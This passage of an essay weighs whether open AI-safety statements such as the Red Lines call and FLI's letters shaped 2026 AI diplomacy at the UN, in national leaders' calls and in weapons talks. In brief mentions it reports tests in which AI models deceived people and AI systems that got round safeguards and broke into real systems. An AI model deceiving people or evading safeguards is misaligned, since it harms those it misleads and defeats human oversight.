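The Red Lines text calls for an operational agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The organisers' own plan, set out in their FAQ, was more modest. They envisaged that by then the UN General Assembly might start work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might start negotiating a treaty. Either step would have been a real achievement but would have fallen short of the demand that more than 300 people signed.

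The earlier steps in the plan don't seem to have succeeded. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, but their account of the year mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit and no endorsement. They also hoped that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would produce a document with clear and verifiable lines.

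In Geneva, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for worldwide controls, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described tests in which AI models deceived people. The agency reported no agreement on red lines, and the next Dialogue is in May 2027. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, as saying that agreement among the 193 member states is "almost impossible". He also reports that the UN launched a commission on AI that week with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but nobody from civil society, the sector that runs the Red Lines campaign.

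AI received far more attention in September, when it came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, it had come up in five. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with 22 initial signatories. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

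That institution would help enforce red lines, but the leaders did not propose any. The call isn't binding, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). It is hard to see how an agreement on the most powerful systems could work without the country where companies build most of them.

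Governments made three more attempts in November. On 9 November, at a meeting that Emmanuel Macron convened, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a joint text. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The second promise is close to one of the campaign's examples, a ban on systems that nobody can shut down, but it comes from companies, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) lists about fifty participants, including the US Treasury secretary.

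The talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November. Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start in 2026, and seven countries proposed this. Instead, governments agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular for blocking stronger language. The outcome matters to the campaign because a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control is among its most familiar examples, and most countries already supported work towards a treaty.

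Later that month, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. Russia proposed the resolution, which is not the one the Red Lines organisers had in mind. It leaves out military uses and mostly concerns developing countries' access to the technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. The full Assembly will consider it in December.

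On 24 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would take the work to late 2027, and the framework could still contain no prohibitions. The Red Lines deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement the signatories demanded.

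### After a statement, or because of it

The campaign missed its deadline but may still have had some influence, since much of what happened in 2026 was in line with its aims. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). It is harder to tell whether the signatures caused any of this.

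Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the leaders' call with Finland's president. He said they were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders' text also mentions AI systems that had recently circumvented safeguards and broken into real systems, probably a reference to the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Finland's foreign minister had spoken a year earlier at the event where the organisers presented the Red Lines call, but the leaders' text does not mention that call or FLI's statement.

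Two months of alarming news could easily have produced the leaders' call without any open statement. The statements may have prepared officials to take the news seriously, but nobody has published evidence of that, such as a minister saying so. Türk's use of "red lines" is also weak evidence of the statements' influence, because he could have picked up the idea in many places. The organisers' FAQ traces such limits to a 2021 UNESCO recommendation and a 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing.

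Some prominent signatories also have influence that does not come from their signatures. Bengio signed both the Red Lines call and the superintelligence statement, but he spoke in Geneva because he co-chairs the UN panel. If delegates listened to him there, it was because of his position and his research.

FLI has sometimes claimed more than the record supports. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), its response to the UN meetings, FLI credits the leaders' declaration to 22 countries, but the 22 signatures come from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. In its headline, FLI wrote that world leaders called to "rein in superintelligence race", though the leaders' text does not mention superintelligence. After the US Senate elections in November, FLI announced that "the pro-human movement is winning", but voters choose senators for many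 reasons, few of them related to a declaration about AI.

Aguirre called the September declarations inspiring but asked every country for measures it could enforce, such as licences for AI developers, criminal liability for executives and a halt to systems that improve themselves. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on, and that Europe and the United States could already use existing laws against those companies. The objection applies at least as strongly to the Red Lines call. But governments can enforce existing laws while negotiating new ones, and existing laws would do little about a developer in a country that doesn't have them.

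### The Asilomar resolution and the older letters

California's resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles is the clearest case of a legislature using signatures. It names the principles and gives the number of signatories in each group, so the principles' influence on the document is clear. The resolution's practical effect is harder to identify, because it expresses the legislature's support without requiring AI companies to do anything. The principles were also easy to endorse because they contained no demands on California.

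The leaders' call, by contrast, could matter a great deal if governments build the institution it proposes, but its connection to any open statement is speculative. Campaigners can most easily prove their influence on documents that have little effect, because those are the ones that quote them.

FLI's 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons has had much longer to take effect. After the November 2026 talks, Max Tegmark complained that states thought it sufficient "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". By his count, the talks began before the letter. The letter may have kept some governments interested, but it did not persuade the military powers whose agreement matters most. This is discouraging for the superintelligence statement, which also asks powerful countries to give up something they may want.

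Sceptics more often point to FLI's 2023 pause letter. It failed in its immediate aim, as no leading company is known to have paused because of it. Harrison Dupré wrote that the letter "pretty much did nothing", citing OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. But that release is poor evidence, because FLI had asked for a pause of at least six months, and one that began in March 2023 could have ended that September, almost two years before GPT-5 came out.

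The letter could still have had effects beyond its demand. It may have made worry about AI more respectable or, as thezvi thinks, given opponents an easy caricature of people who worry. Either effect could have been large, and a model's release date can't distinguish between them.

Because Team Human collects postal codes, CAIS could get better evidence on whether the signatures influence representatives. It could deliver them to a randomly chosen half of House districts first and to the rest a few months later, then compare how many representatives in each half made a statement on AI or backed a bill. With 435 districts, the test would detect only a fairly large effect, and members who talk to each other would blur the difference between the two groups. But it would delay delivery by only a few months in half the districts.
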